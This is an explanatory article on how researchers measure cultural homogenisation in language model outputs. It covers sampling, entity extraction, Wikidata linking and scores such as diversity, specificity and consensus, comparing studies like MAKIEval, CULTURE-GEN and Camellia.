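# Measuring cultural homogenisation in language model outputs: entity diversity, specificity and consensus

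## What does it mean for a model's output to be culturally narrow?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text in response to other text. When someone asks it for a story about a family dinner or a description of a wedding guest, the answer usually names particular things, such as a dish or a garment. In research on language models, cultural homogenisation means a narrowing in the range of these things, whether within one culture, across cultures or across models. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure it since 2023. The fullest method is to collect many short texts, pick out the foods, books, songs and clothes in them, work out which country each item comes from, and score the resulting sets. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example, an automatic framework that covers 13 languages and 19 countries and regions.

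### One prompt, many answers

A single answer cannot show that a model's output is culturally narrow. A story in which a Portuguese family eats grilled sardines is fine on its own, but it may be a problem if the next forty stories also include sardines. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) found this kind of repetition in maths problems that models had adapted to local settings. Individual problems could look apt, but the same names, foods and places recurred across the set.

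A model's answers to the same prompt can vary because it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with some randomness. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. A different draw early on can lead to a different answer. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible answers, some common and some rare. For free text, the practical way to estimate that distribution is to send the prompt many times and count the answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's factual claims about a topic this way. It also varies the wording, using 200 prompt templates per topic, which is a sensible precaution because a single phrasing could itself make the answers more alike.

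The number of texts collected per prompt matters a good deal. If a dish has a one-in-200 chance of appearing in any given text, it has about a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 50 texts and about a 92% chance in 500. Zhao and colleagues collected 500 texts per prompt from each model.

Whoever runs the test also decides how much randomness to allow. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and a setting called top-p removes the least likely ones before the draw. In *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of sameness in the output of more than 70 models, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) set temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.9, which limited each draw to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. This cutoff can remove a rare dish before the outputs are counted, so any narrowness score describes a model together with its settings.

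### Three kinds of narrowness

"Narrow" can mean three things here, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose researchers ask each of five models many times for a short text about a person from Portugal having dinner, then do the same for Peru.

| Invented model | Dinners for Portugal | Dinners for Peru |
|---|---|---|
| A | grilled sardines, almost every time | ceviche, almost every time |
| B | thirty dishes, from pizza to fried rice | the same thirty dishes |
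| C | salt cod, almost every time | stir-fried beef, almost every time |
| D | forty Portuguese dishes | forty Peruvian dishes |
| E | the same forty as model D | the same forty as model D |

Model A is narrow within a culture: it gives Portugal and Peru different dinners, but only one each. Model B is narrow across cultures, because it produces the same wide range of dishes whichever country the prompt names. Models D and E look excellent when tested separately, but they are narrow across models because both produce the same eighty dishes. Models A and C are each as narrow as possible within a culture, yet they have no dish in common.

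Real models can come close to model A. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, named the same novel in 499 of 500 English texts about an American reader.

*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of possible narrowness across cultures. Models completed sentences about a neighbour of a stated nationality, and swimming came out as a typical form of exercise for 46 nationalities. This may be because the models draw on a small range of cultural items or because people in much of the world swim, and the repetition alone does not show which.

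The evidence on narrowness across models is the most disputed. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They described the answers as forming two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Over 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They computed similarity from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists.

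Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Weavers appeared in only 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and dozens of other comparisons were rarer still. So the concentration is real, but it consists of one dominant answer and a long tail of others. Much of that tail came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that settled on one, the river's share rose to 85.1%. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so it is a poor guide to the other subjects.

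Their more serious objection is that two answers to the same prompt can score as similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that expressed plainly different ideas in response to the same prompt, between 20% and 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8, the level used as a sign of convergence. Same-prompt pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after correcting for this effect. But nobody in this exchange collected answers from people, who might also converge on the same ideas, so it is hard to say whether the remaining convergence is large or small.

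### Cultural entities, and what they leave out

A cultural entity is a nameable item of culture in a text: a dish, a book, a song, a garment. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) studies such items because they belong to a people's heritage and can stand for a region's identity. The practical reasons for studying them are at least as strong. Anyone can check whether a text mentions Peking duck, whereas two readers may well disagree about whether the text sounds Chinese. The dish also has names in other languages, so a researcher can tell when an English text and a Chinese text mention the same thing. Researchers can also easily compare sets of items, such as nine dishes from one model and ninety from another.

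Counting entities also avoids part of the difficulty with similarity scores. Two 50-word texts about a Portuguese dinner will resemble each other whatever is on the plate, because the prompt dictates the scene. A list of dishes sets the scene aside. (Only part of the difficulty, since the prompt still limits which dishes are plausible.)

Counting entities leaves the rest of the text unmeasured. Zhao and colleagues state that their framework does not cover values, political ideology or moral reasoning. A count of garments would also miss the style of the sentences about clothing that Li and colleagues collected. For African-Islamic countries and much of Asia, GPT-4 put the word "traditional" or the name of the culture into nearly every sentence, which makes those cultures sound like exceptions to an unstated norm.

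Plot may be the largest omission. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The stories include local details, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but they overwhelmingly share one plot, in which someone in a small town or village settles a minor conflict by reviving tradition and organising a community event. Because each story seems to be about a particular person in a particular place, readers can see the sameness only by reading many of them together.

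Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. They collected English children's stories for 193 nationalities on 125 topics from five models, and trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story. Then they deleted the words most strongly tied to each nationality until the classifier could no longer tell the stories apart, which required removing between 9% and 17% of the vocabulary. The remaining text was more alike across nationalities than the original stories had been, down to repeated strings of words, which suggests a shared template with local names added. The five models were not leading systems by 2026, and children's stories are a formulaic genre. Even so, the two studies together mean that a model could get a good entity score, for example by naming each country's own food, and still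 write very uniform stories.

To compare entities across languages, researchers need a way to record that two names refer to the same thing. Many use Wikidata, an open database launched in October 2012 by the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Volunteers and automated programs edit it, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Each item has an identifier, or QID, made up of the letter Q and a number, which is the same in every language. *To Kill a Mockingbird* and its German title, *Wer die Nachtigall stört*, both correspond to Q212340. Each item also has names and alternative names in many languages, along with statements about it, such as its author or country of origin. Different items can share a name. "Elvis Presley" is the label of both the singer (Q303) and a self-titled album (Q610926), so a program that looks up a name must still choose between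 candidates before it can count entities.

### From masked words to free text

In the earliest of these tests, Naous and colleagues took Arabic posts from Twitter/X that mentioned an item such as a dish, a drink or a place of worship, and replaced the item with a blank. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to Arab and Western candidates for the blank. The candidates came from a list of 20,368 entities of eight types, drawn from Wikidata and a large web crawl. In posts whose wording plainly called for something Arab, a well-adapted model should almost never give the Western item a higher probability. The models they tested did so in roughly 40% to 60% of comparisons, about as often as in posts with no cultural cue. This is good evidence that the models lean towards Western items, but the test does not measure how many different items a model would produce when writing freely,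 because the researchers supplied the list.

In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked models in eleven languages to list ten public holidays, ten songs, ten books and so on, without mentioning a country. They gave a point for each item that belonged to the culture of the language in use. ChatGPT averaged 7.3 out of 10 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. Its holiday lists in Chinese and Arabic both included Thanksgiving. They measured values and opinions separately, using established surveys. The language of the question is an ambiguous cue, though, since a person who asks in Arabic for ten songs has not asked for ten Arab songs. Sampling a ten-item list only a few times also shows little about the distribution of a model's answers.

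*CULTURE-GEN* measures repetition by counting how many different items models name for each country. Li and colleagues had three models continue sentences that began with "My neighbor is" and a nationality, for 110 countries and regions and eight topics, with 100 samples for each combination. They then extracted the items named, which they called culture symbols. They also ran the prompts with no nationality and found that, in two of the models, these default items overlapped most with those for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. For the two models with accessible probabilities, they assigned items to countries using the model's own associations rather than an outside database. The method can therefore cover any country, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people from that country would recognise the items as theirs.

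In 2025, MAKIEval combined repeated sampling with free text, several languages and an outside reference. Its prompts ask for about 50 words on an everyday scene, such as a person having dinner or reading a favourite book. Neutral prompts give no cultural cue, explicit prompts name a country, and implicit prompts give only a personal name common in that country. A second model extracts the entities, and Wikidata supplies their identifiers and countries, which are then used to calculate the scores. Zhao and colleagues applied this method to seven models, all released in 2024 or earlier.

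Diversity is the number of different entities in a set of answers. Specificity is the share of those entities that belong to the country the prompt asks about. Consensus is how much a model's entities overlap when it receives the same prompt in two languages. A fourth score, granularity, distinguishes particular items, such as spaghetti, from general classes, such as pasta dishes.

These scores correspond only loosely to the three kinds of narrowness. Diversity comes closest to measuring narrowness within a culture. Specificity is relevant to narrowness across cultures, since the invented model B would score badly on it, but model A would get a perfect score with a single dish per country. Consensus compares languages within one model. None of the four scores compares the entities of one model with those of another, so models D and E would score highly throughout, and their scores would not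 show that they had produced the same eighty dishes.

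## How do researchers get foods, books and songs out of generated text?

All four scores are calculated from lists of entities. To make these lists, researchers have to decide what to ask, in which languages and how many times, and then find the dishes and book titles in the replies. MAKIEval is a good example to follow step by step because Zhao and colleagues published their prompts and checked part of the process by hand.

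### From a template to six million texts

They chose six topics: food, beverages, clothing, books, music and transportation. They wanted parts of daily life that are concrete and easy to compare across languages. (Transportation fits this aim least well, since a bus is much the same thing in Mexico City and Seoul.)

The 13 languages are Arabic, English, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish and two written forms of Chinese, Simplified and Traditional. Most have one matching country or region among the 19, such as Iran for Persian, Taiwan for Traditional Chinese and the United Arab Emirates for Arabic. Spanish has three (Spain, Mexico and Argentina) and English has five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Nigeria). Zhao and colleagues combined every language with every country, so the set includes, for example, Thai prompts about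 Argentina.

The researchers ran five of the seven models on their own hardware: Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 from the United States, Mistral from France, Qwen2.5 from China and Aya Expanse from Canada. They used the other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and China's DeepSeek-V3, through the companies' public interfaces. Four of the models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough gauge of its size).

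The dinner prompts differ only in how they describe the person who is eating:

| Prompt type | Who is having dinner | Versions per language and topic |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | a person | 1 |
| Explicit | a person from Spain, from Japan and so on | 19 |
| Implicit | a man or a woman with a typical name, such as Juan | 2 |

Fifteen native speakers, at least one for each language, reviewed the templates. Small differences remain and are probably unavoidable. For example, the Turkish template refers to a citizen of the country, rather than a person from it as in English, because Turkish would otherwise need a different ending for each country's name.

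The last column of the table is inferred. Zhao and colleagues report 1,716 prompts, which equals 13 languages × 6 topics × 22 versions, and 22 is the sum of one neutral, 19 explicit and two implicit prompts. If that is how they reached the total, each language had only one man's name and one woman's name, and the results for implicit prompts could depend heavily on the names chosen.

However, the reported number of texts is wrong. The paper gives a total of more than 85.8 million, but 500 responses to each of 1,716 prompts makes 858,000 texts per model, or about 6 million for all seven models. Because 85.8 million is exactly 100 times the figure for one model, a misplaced decimal point seems likely. The error does not affect the scores, which depend on the 500 responses to each prompt, but the study is about a fourteenth of its reported size.

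Zhao and colleagues set temperature to 0.7, top-p to 0.9 and top-k to 10 for the five models they ran on their own hardware. Top-k is a second cutoff that keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, here ten. These settings are fairly restrictive. For *CULTURE-GEN*, Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50, which let through many more unlikely words. The two models accessed through public interfaces may have run with different settings, so a gap in diversity between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, for example, could come partly from the sampling.

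### Finding the entities

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract foods, books and songs from six million texts, which were too many for people to read. They told it to pick out words or phrases of certain types, label each with its type, and return nothing else. The types depended on the topic. For food, they were dish names, dish categories, specific ingredients and ingredient categories. For books, they were titles, genres and authors. The model also extracted places and people's names for other analyses.

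In the invented sentence "In Valencia, Juan finishes his paella and reaches for the fruit," a correct extraction would label paella as a dish name, fruit as an ingredient category, Valencia as a place and Juan as a person. The labels are coarser for some topics than for others. Clothing has labels only for types and fashion styles, so a kimono and a shirt get the same label. This affects the granularity score, which relies on these labels.

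Zhao and colleagues say they checked the extraction by sampling 50 sentences per topic in English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, or 300 sentences per language. One native speaker of each language judged the results, and the researchers summarise these judgements with the standard measures of precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct. Recall is the share of items in the text that the program found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Suppose a batch of texts contains 100 food items and the program returns 110, of which 97 are correct. Recall is then 97%, precision is 88% and F1 is 92%.

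In the paper's check, F1 was 91% in Arabic, 92% in Hindi, 94% in Chinese and 95% in English. Recall was at least 97% in all four languages, while precision ranged from 86% to 91%. The paper also lists results for nine other languages, from 90% in Persian to 97% in German, although its description of the check mentions only four. In English, food scored about 92% and beverages about 91%, while every other topic exceeded 96%.

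GPT-4o-mini rarely misses an item, but about one in eight of the items it extracts should not be there. In all four languages, it sometimes labelled utensils as food. Zhao and colleagues point out that the next step, which links each item to Wikidata, can discard a spoon because nothing in its entry leads to a food category. This step is less likely to help when the mistaken item is itself a food, such as a dish that the text mentions only in a figure of speech.

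A precision of 88% may also understate the error in a count of different items. If a model names the same dish in 499 of 500 texts and the program wrongly extracts a napkin as a food from the other, precision is 99.8%, but the number of different foods doubles from one to two. Such errors distort the count most when outputs are most repetitive, and they make those outputs look more varied than they are.

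The check has two gaps. Each language had only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed, for example over whether broth is a dish or an ingredient. The results are also broken down by language and topic, but not by the model that wrote the text. GPT-4o-mini is one of the seven models under test, and it might extract items more accurately from its own prose than from Mistral's. The high recall leaves little room for a large effect, but a small one is possible.

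### Blanks, half-sentences and lists

Researchers use free text mainly because it is close to what people request from these models. But it takes a lot of work to analyse, and extracting the entities can introduce errors. Other studies avoid some of this by restricting how models can answer.

The most controlled format is a passage with a blank to fill. *CAMeL* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues) used it in Arabic to measure how often a model gave a Western entity a higher probability than a non-Western one. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages, using 2,173 passages based on social media posts and 19,530 entities that native speakers had classed as Asian or Western.

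In passages that called for a local item, such as a post about what the writer must try on a trip to Korea, the four models tested mostly scored between 30% and 40%. A model that ignored culture might score around 50%, so these models had some ability to fill the blank appropriately. But removing the local cue raised their scores surprisingly little.

Comparing candidates for a blank needs no extraction, and it can reveal a preference between two items that a model would almost never mention unprompted. But if a model would write one dish once in a million texts and another twice, the comparison records a clear preference that no user would notice. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and a list of candidates prepared in advance. *Camellia* found 253 Indian dishes in Wikidata with Hindi names but only 24 with Malayalam names, so the researchers had to search web pages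 for more and sort the results by hand. Its categories are also broad; "Western" covers Europe and North America, including Mexico, but not Australia.

The way models split words into tokens can also distort the scores. When a name takes several tokens, Naous and colleagues multiply their probabilities. Each probability is below one, so a name that splits into five tokens tends to score lower than a name that splits into two, whatever culture it comes from. They found that models tended to do better in languages whose script had more tokens in the model's vocabulary. They read this as a sign of richer training data, which is plausible, but part of the effect could come from names splitting into fewer tokens, which leaves fewer probabilities to multiply.

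Researchers can also let the model fill in the blank itself. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) does this and collects ten responses to each prompt.

*CULTURE-GEN* uses a format between fill-in-the-blank and free text. For food, the model continues a sentence about what a neighbour probably likes to eat for dinner. Li and colleagues stopped each continuation at the first full stop or after 30 tokens, so most of the text they collected is the answer itself. Such short continuations take little compute to generate, and the answers are easy to extract. The wording also leads the model towards a stereotype, because asking what an Albanian neighbour "probably" likes is asking for the most typical Albanian thing. Some prompts assume much more, such as one about the statue on the front door of the neighbour's house, which is used whether or not people in that country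 put statues there.

Li and colleagues got no valid answers in this format from the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which they attributed to safeguards. For those two families, they instead tested versions without the training that turns a model into an assistant, although most people use the assistants. They also did not link items to a database, so "Ariana Grande" and "songs by Ariana Grande" could count as two items.

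The simplest method is to ask models directly for foods, books or songs. Wang, Jiao and colleagues requested lists of ten, as described above, while *The One-Word Census* (2026) asks 105 models to name a food, an author or an article of clothing in a single word, eight times each. Eight answers are too few to describe one model's range, but the format suits a comparison between models, which MAKIEval's scores don't include. The one-word rule excludes Peking duck and most book titles.

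Lists have a subtler problem, because their items are not independent. A model that has just written "spaghetti" will normally name something else next, so even a model that puts spaghetti into nearly every story can list ten different dishes on request. Li and colleagues make the related objection that a list shows what a model can name, and a model may be able to name plenty of Kenyan dishes without using any of them in a story about a Kenyan family. This objection is strong for research on homogenisation, where the concern is what models write by default.

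The format requested for a reply can also affect the answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used 31 naming prompts of the same kind but asked for a particular format instead of a one-word reply, and answers became much less varied. A researcher who asks for a machine-readable list of dishes to avoid the extraction step therefore risks causing the narrowness that the study is meant to measure. MAKIEval avoids this because the models under test write ordinary prose, which GPT-4o-mini then turns into a structured list.

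### Length and the language of the answer

Longer texts can mention more entities, however researchers elicit them. Suppose a dish accounts for one in 500 of a model's food mentions, and that the mentions are independent. Across 500 texts, the dish has a 63% chance of appearing at least once if each text mentions one food, and a 95% chance if each mentions three. A wordier model can therefore get a higher diversity score than a terser one with the same preferences.

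MAKIEval's limit of about 50 words reduces this problem but does not remove it, because models do not count words reliably. The limit also differs in Chinese, where it is about 50 characters, or perhaps 30 words, since many Chinese words take two characters. If the Chinese texts show less diversity, their shorter length could be part of the reason.

In pilot tests, Mistral often replied in English to prompts in other languages, and Qwen replied in Chinese, in up to 80% of responses. Zhao and colleagues solved this by adding a line to the prompts for these two models, such as "Please answer in English", written in the language they wanted. The other five models did not get the extra line, which is a slight inconsistency, but leaving the problem alone would have been far worse. If Qwen had answered both Turkish and Chinese prompts in Chinese, a comparison between the two languages would have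 compared Chinese texts with each other, and the overlap would have looked like cultural knowledge that holds across languages.

Zhao and colleagues initially included Hausa and Yoruba, both widely spoken in Nigeria, but the open models often produced text that was incoherent or unrelated to the prompt. They dropped both languages, which was reasonable because a count of dishes in garbled text means very little. As a result, every text about Nigeria, the only African country in the study, is in a language from elsewhere. The averages across 13 languages also leave out the languages in which these models performed worst.

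## How is an entity matched to a country?

Extraction produces a long list of names in several languages. Before scoring it, researchers need to know which names refer to the same entity and which country each entity comes from. MAKIEval gets both from Wikidata. It uses Wikidata identifiers to measure diversity and consensus, and the countries to measure specificity.

### From a German title to the United States

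In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model receives a request in German for a short text about a person from the United States reading a favourite book, and its answer mentions *Wer die Nachtigall stört*. The program searches the German names in Wikidata, including alternative ones, and finds the entry for *To Kill a Mockingbird*. It then copies the country of origin, the United States, into a table. For books and songs, it also looks up the nationality of the author or performer where there is one.

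In the same table, *Der Hobbit* is matched to the United Kingdom, and the Chinese title of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* is matched to France. One Chinese text mentions a science fiction novel without giving a title, so the mention is matched to an entry for the genre, which has an identifier but no country.

If the search in the prompt's language fails, the program searches the English names. This helps when a title appears in English in a German text. It probably helps much less with a dish written in Thai or Hindi script, because the program doesn't translate the name and English labels are nearly always in Latin letters. A dish that has an entry can therefore go unmatched if nobody has added its name in the prompt's language.

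The program linked about 55,600 names to 24,042 entries, counting each topic separately. Zhao and colleagues treat a low ratio of entries to names as a sign that the program connects names across languages well, but wrongly merging different things would also lower the ratio. Their published ratios run from 7% to 20%, while the counts beside them give 31% to 62%. They checked the extraction by hand but report no similar check that names were matched to the right entry or country, so the error rate of this step is unknown.

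### The fruit or the film

"Lemon" is the name of both a fruit and a film. To choose between them, the program collects every entry with a matching name and follows three kinds of link upwards. "Instance of" connects a particular thing to its kind, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird* to literary work. "Subclass of" connects a kind to a broader kind, and "part of" connects a piece to a whole. A path from the fruit might run through citrus fruit to food, while paths from the film lead only to films and other creative works, so the program keeps the fruit when the topic is food. A candidate needs only one path to a relevant category. If no candidate has one, the program discards the item.

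This should work well when the candidates are different kinds of thing, but it is less clear what happens when they are the same kind. For example, Adele, who is British, and Lionel Richie, who is American, each recorded a song called "Hello", and both songs should lead to music. Zhao and colleagues do not describe how the program would choose between them.

People may also be matched wrongly. Wikidata classes Elvis Presley as an instance of human and lists his work as a singer under a separate property, occupation, which is not among the three links. The album that shares his name does link to music, so the program could choose the album over the man unless it has a special rule for authors and performers. In this case the country would be the same, but the count of different entities could still be wrong.

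The links in Wikidata's hierarchy are uneven because volunteers create them case by case. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, attributes inconsistencies to the database's lack of a formally defined scheme of categories. Zhao and colleagues had hoped to use the hierarchy for the granularity score, but found it too inconsistent across languages and cultures and used GPT-4o-mini's labels instead. They kept the hierarchy for choosing between candidates, which is reasonable because deciding whether something is a food is easier than deciding how specific a food it is. But if a volunteer has left out one link between a real dish and the "food" category, the program may discard that dish.

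### Where the missing items go

Zhao and colleagues could not match roughly a third of the extracted items to any valid entry. The average share varied by topic:

| Topic | Items without a valid match |
|---|---|
| Clothing | 35.9% |
| Books | 33.3% |
| Food | 32.2% |
| Music | 31.1% |
| Beverages | 30.6% |
| Transportation | 26.0% |

They checked the unmatched items by hand and found "clear signs of hallucination", with models often making up book titles, songs and dishes. Discarding these is sensible, since a model shouldn't earn a higher diversity score by inventing novels. But they do not report how many of the unmatched items were invented, and the pattern across topics suggests that invention is only part of the explanation. Vehicles are harder to make up than titles, yet the program failed to match a quarter of the transportation items. It did worst on clothing, where models also have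 little reason to invent anything.

Some of the loss probably comes from the extraction step. About one in eight extracted items should not have been on the list. If the matching step removes all of them, as it should with spoons, they account for around 12 percentage points of the loss. Differences in wording between the texts and Wikidata could explain more of it, especially for clothing. For example, a text may mention a "faded denim jacket", but Wikidata is unlikely to have an entry by that name even if it has one for denim jackets.

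Wikidata may lack real items from poorly documented cultures, which would be more worrying. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its information may be incomplete or inaccurate, but describe such cases as rare and their effect as limited. Other researchers' experience gives reason to doubt this, at least for food.

While building *Camellia*, Naous and colleagues found that Wikidata covered authors, places and sports clubs well enough in all nine Asian languages, but its coverage of food, drinks and first names was much patchier. It had Hindi names for 253 Indian dishes, which was one of the better results. The finished *Camellia* list has 605 Indian dishes, so more than half did not come from those Hindi entries.

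In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), at Google and Columbia University, similarly found that local people knew of cultural items that neither Wikidata nor a language model had provided. They collected items from Wikidata and asked the model for more. People in nine countries, including Ghana, Indonesia and Germany, then supplied about 200 further items for each of three topics: food, clothing and festivals.

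An item's entry can also contain too little information to be useful. *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production* (2023) compared Wikidata's entries on people from Vietnam and Germany. Wikidata had far fewer entries on Vietnamese people, and those entries had names in fewer languages and contained fewer facts. Ripoll and colleagues cite a study that found nine times as many statements about Western artworks as about non-Western ones. But they call the evidence for a cultural gap "somewhat ambiguous", partly because researchers struggle to separate culture from language and citizenship.

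The most recent figures are from *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026), which uses an August 2026 snapshot of 6.5 million entries on people. All the entries had an English name, 68% had a German one, 42% a Chinese one and 18% a Hindi one. Only 38% listed any citizenship. About 53% of the citizenship statements were for countries in Western Europe and North America, which have 14% of the world's population.

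These figures matter for MAKIEval because it uses the nationality of authors and performers. They probably exaggerate the problem for the writers that models mention most, since famous people tend to have fuller database entries than average. But a novelist known mainly in Kerala is less likely to have a full entry, and a diversity score should capture how often models mention such people.

Both explanations are partly right, but the published figures can't show how much each contributes because they give losses by topic, not by country. Even a breakdown by country would leave some doubt. A high loss for Nigeria could mean that Wikidata has few Nigerian dishes, or that models know few and invent the rest, and both are likely where a culture has less written about it online. People from each country could settle this by sorting a sample of the unmatched items into real, invented and badly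 extracted. Outsiders would struggle to tell an invented dish from a real one they had never heard of. Until someone does this sorting, a low count of items for a poorly documented culture could reflect the database as well as the model.

### Lists, associations and repositories

To avoid depending on Wikidata in this way, some researchers have tried preparing a list of items by hand, using the model's own associations, or building a larger reference collection.

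A hand-checked list gives the most trustworthy labels. For *Camellia*, nine of the researchers each labelled items in their native language as Asian or Western, and a second group of native speakers then labelled the same items independently. Agreement was high. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.78 for Japanese to 0.97 for Gujarati.

The question was also fairly easy. Annotators had to tell nihari, a Pakistani stew, from lasagne, but not a Pakistani stew from an Indian one or an Austrian pastry from a Hungarian one, since all of Europe and North America shared one label. Annotators would probably agree less often if they had 19 countries to choose from.

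The work took a year and covered six Asian cultures. As Li and colleagues note about the earlier Arabic list, this approach only works for cultures with good annotators. It also suits fill-in-the-blank tests better than free text, where a model can name a dish that isn't on the list, which someone must then label or leave out.

In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li and colleagues used a model's probabilities to match entities to nationalities. If a model had written that a neighbour likes sashimi, for example, they computed the probability it gave to a pair of sentences, roughly "My neighbor probably likes to eat sashimi. My neighbor is probably Japanese". They repeated this with all 110 nationalities and rescaled the results to add up to 1, so the average share was 1/110, or about 0.9%. They assigned sashimi to a nationality if that nationality's share was above average and the model had also named sashimi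 when writing about it. One of the models, Mistral, favoured certain nationalities whatever the item, so they first corrected its results using sentences that named no particular item.

The threshold is low, which may explain why swimming was matched to 46 nationalities. If a model links an item to no country in particular, the shares will all be close to 0.9%, and many will land slightly above it by chance. A long list of nationalities may therefore mean only that the item has no strong association. The method also accepts the model's associations without checking them. Mistral associated qi gong, a Chinese practice of movement and breathing, with five places in East and Southeast Asia and also with Austria, so the data includes Austria among qi gong's nationalities.

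This works for studying what a model associates with Austria, which was the aim, but not for checking whether the model is right. Li and colleagues could not get GPT-4's probabilities, so for that model they used whatever it had named for each country.

Stepanyan and colleagues took a third approach and built a large collection, SCALE, from several sources. It covers 29 countries and seven topics, though landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the data. They started with a Wikidata snapshot from August 2024. They then asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 30 more items for each country and topic, and repeated the request ten times, each time excluding everything already on the list. This produced up to 300 new suggestions for each combination, such as Mexican festivals. They also added the contributions from people in nine countries.

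Language models make things up, so some of the suggestions needed checking. To save money, the researchers ranked them by web search popularity and had people check only the least popular 30%, because they expected invented items to attract few searches. Popularity may help identify invented items, but it is a poor guide to whether an item belongs to the country. If Gemini listed the beret as German clothing, the beret could be popular enough to enter the German list unchecked.

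Three people from the relevant country judged each item selected for checking, and one "yes" was enough to keep it. The researchers chose this rule to keep regional items that most people in a country might not know, but it also lets in more mistakes. If each annotator wrongly accepts a bad item 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, 27% of bad items will get through. Requiring two votes out of three would cut this to about 3%, but would also exclude some genuine local dishes.

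SCALE's wider coverage is probably worth some errors when measuring the breadth of what models write. Its use of Gemini is more of a problem, because Stepanyan and colleagues then used the collection to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model from the same family. The two models may share some misconceptions about which items belong to which country.

### Rice, hummus, tea and *Lolita*

Some items, such as rice, have no obvious country under any method. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an Arabic text about a person from China having dinner mentions rice and grilled meat, and the program links the rice to the identifier Q5090. This link is useful for comparing languages, but it is weak evidence about China, even though people there eat a lot of rice. If a database gives such an item no country, as with the science fiction genre, the item cannot count as Chinese, Indian or anything else.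 If the database named China, where farmers first domesticated Asian rice, then rice in a story about an Indian family would be counted as foreign.

Hummus is hard to match to one country because several have a claim to it. The earliest known mention is in a 13th-century cookbook from Syria, and people eat the dish across the Levant and Egypt. MPR News' *Give chickpeas a chance* (2016) reported that around 2010 Lebanon tried to register the name with the European Union, as France has done with Champagne. Lebanese officials presented this as protection against appropriation by Israel, according to the University of Amsterdam's *‘Hummus Wars’*, but the effort has not succeeded. Meanwhile, the two countries competed to make the world's largest serving, and Lebanon won with more than ten tonnes.

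A database could list one country for hummus, list several, or give a region such as the Levant. If it lists only Lebanon, a Syrian family's hummus counts as foreign. A region is more accurate, but it won't match any country in a prompt unless researchers decide which countries belong to it. Listing several countries seems best, as long as a match with any one of them is enough. The choice can affect real data such as SCALE, which uses lavash as an example of Armenian food, although people also bake this flatbread in Iran, another of SCALE's 29 countries.

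Books raise a different problem, because authors move. J. R. R. Tolkien was born in what is now South Africa but moved to England as a small child, so Wikidata's British label for *The Hobbit*, as it appears in MAKIEval's table, is surely right. *Lolita* is harder to assign, because Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia, wrote the book in English while living in the United States, and first published it in Paris. Any of the three countries is defensible. MAKIEval collects both a work's country of origin and its author's nationality, but Zhao and colleagues do not explain which one the program uses when they disagree.

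The country an entity comes from can differ from the country it belongs to, most clearly when a dish or drink has been adopted from abroad. Tea comes from China, but a story in which a British family drinks tea is distinctly British. A strict match by origin would still count the tea as Chinese. It would also count ramen as Chinese, because ramen developed in Japan from Chinese noodle soups, although most people now think of it as Japanese.

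Clothing has the opposite problem, since people may no longer wear the items that come from their country. Naous and colleagues had included clothing in their Arabic test but dropped it from *Camellia*. They noted that many people in Pakistan wear the shalwar kameez, a tunic and loose trousers, every day, whereas people in China now mostly keep the robes called hanfu for special occasions. This made it hard to find natural conversations about traditional clothing in some of the languages. It would also distort a test based on origin:

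| Text about | Item | Match by origin | Match by present-day use |
|---|---|---|---|
| a teacher in Pakistan going to work | shalwar kameez | yes | yes |
| a teacher in China going to work | hanfu | yes | no |
| a teacher in China going to work | jeans | no | yes |
| a family in Britain at breakfast | tea | no | yes |

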